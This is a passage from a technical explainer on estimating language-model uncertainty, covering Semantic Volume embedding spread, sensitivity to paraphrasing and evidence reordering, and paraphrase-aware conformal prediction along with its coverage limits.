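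*Semantic Volume* (2025) applies a similar idea to both questions and answers. It turns several versions of a text into embeddings and measures how widely they spread. For two embeddings of length one with a cosine similarity of *s*, the squared area they span is 1 − *s*², which is 0.10 for a similarity of 0.95 and 0.75 for 0.5. Widely spread versions of the question suggest that it is ambiguous, and widely spread answers suggest that the model is uncertain. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't address confidently wrong answers.

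Rewording the question without running a new search is unlikely to expose a misleading passage, because the model can copy the same false answer from it each time.

Some changes to the input also affect the model more than they should. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) found that, across 24 scenarios, paraphrasing almost always kept the model's probabilities within a preset margin, but reordering the same evidence had a larger effect. A detector that shuffles retrieved passages and treats any resulting change as a warning could therefore flag good answers.

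*Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combines paraphrases with conformal prediction, which produces a set of answers that should contain the correct one at a chosen rate. To set the threshold for a 90% rate using 99 labelled questions, a developer scores how poorly the correct answer fits each question, sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest. For a new question, the set includes every answer whose score is no higher than that threshold.

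The 90% rate holds on average as long as the new questions come from the same source as the labelled ones. For the guarantee to cover corrupted passages, the labelled questions would need to include the same kinds of corruption in about the same proportions. Paraphrase-aware scores make the method more stable when users word their questions differently, but the paper doesn't address changes of topic, outdated facts or hostile changes to the input. Using six versions of each prompt made the method about 23 to 83 times slower than using one.
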